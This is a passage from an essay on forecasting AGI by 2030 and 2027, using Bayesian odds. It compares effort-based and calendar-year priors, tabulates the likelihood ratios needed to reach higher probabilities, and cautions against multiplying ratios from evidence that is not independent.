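A forecaster can calculate how much evidence it would take to move from the prior to a much higher probability. The calculation is simplest in odds. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence would be if AGI were going to arrive by the chosen date than if it were not.

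Under the effort-based prior, the odds of AGI are the number of future doublings divided by the number of failures, both virtual and real. The middle case has 0.602 future doublings by 2030 and 28.7 failures, so the odds are 1 to 48, or a 2.1% chance. The calendar-year prior has 4 future years and 369 failures, so the odds are 1 to 92. Reaching a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 therefore requires evidence that is about 48 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't, starting from the effort-based prior, or 92 times as likely starting from the calendar-year prior.

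| Starting forecast | Chance by 2030 | Evidence needed for 10% | For 50% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.1% | 10 to 1 | 92 to 1 | 830 to 1 |
| Average of calendar years and effort | 1.5% | 7 to 1 | 66 to 1 | 590 to 1 |
| Effort, middle case | 2.1% | 5 to 1 | 48 to 1 | 430 to 1 |
| Effort, first-trial probability of 1/1000 | 0.8% | 13 to 1 | 118 to 1 | 1,060 to 1 |
| Effort, first-trial probability of 1/100 | 3.5% | 3 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 250 to 1 |

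Measuring trials by effort instead of calendar years changes the prior by a factor of about two, and varying the first-trial probability across its reasonable range changes it by a factor of four. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 48 to 1 would bring someone who started with the effort-based prior to 50%, and someone who started with the calendar-year prior to 34%. That difference could matter for a decision, but it is small compared with the gap between either prior and the AI Futures Project's forecast.

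A made-up example shows what such ratios require. Suppose the chance of seeing agents as capable as OpenAI's by the end of 2026 was 80% if AGI will arrive by 2030, and 5% if it won't. Such agents are then 16 times as likely in the first case, so seeing them raises the chance of AGI by 2030 to 25% for someone whose starting estimate was based on research effort, and to 15% for someone whose estimate was based on calendar years. Forecasters disagree mostly about numbers like the 5%, that is, about how often AI could become this good at research and still fail to become AGI within four years.

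The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 requires stronger evidence. If its milestone is roughly the same as AGI, the effort-based prior gives it odds of 1 to 191. Raising the probability to 35% takes evidence favouring early AGI by about 100 to 1, and raising it to 65% takes about 350 to 1. Several moderately convincing observations can produce ratios this high if they are independent, because their ratios multiply. For example, five observations that each favour early AGI by 3 to 1 together favour it by 243 to 1.

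However, the observations have to be independent, and most evidence about AI is not. Better benchmark scores, faster research at one laboratory and earlier dates from forecasters can all result from the same improvement in the same models. Multiplying the ratios for all three would then count that improvement three times.

A forecaster can also count the growth of the field twice. A prior based on research effort already includes rapid hiring, so the forecaster should not use it again as evidence for early AGI. If the prior is based on calendar years instead, the forecaster can treat the hiring as evidence and adjust the forecast by roughly the factor of two between the priors.
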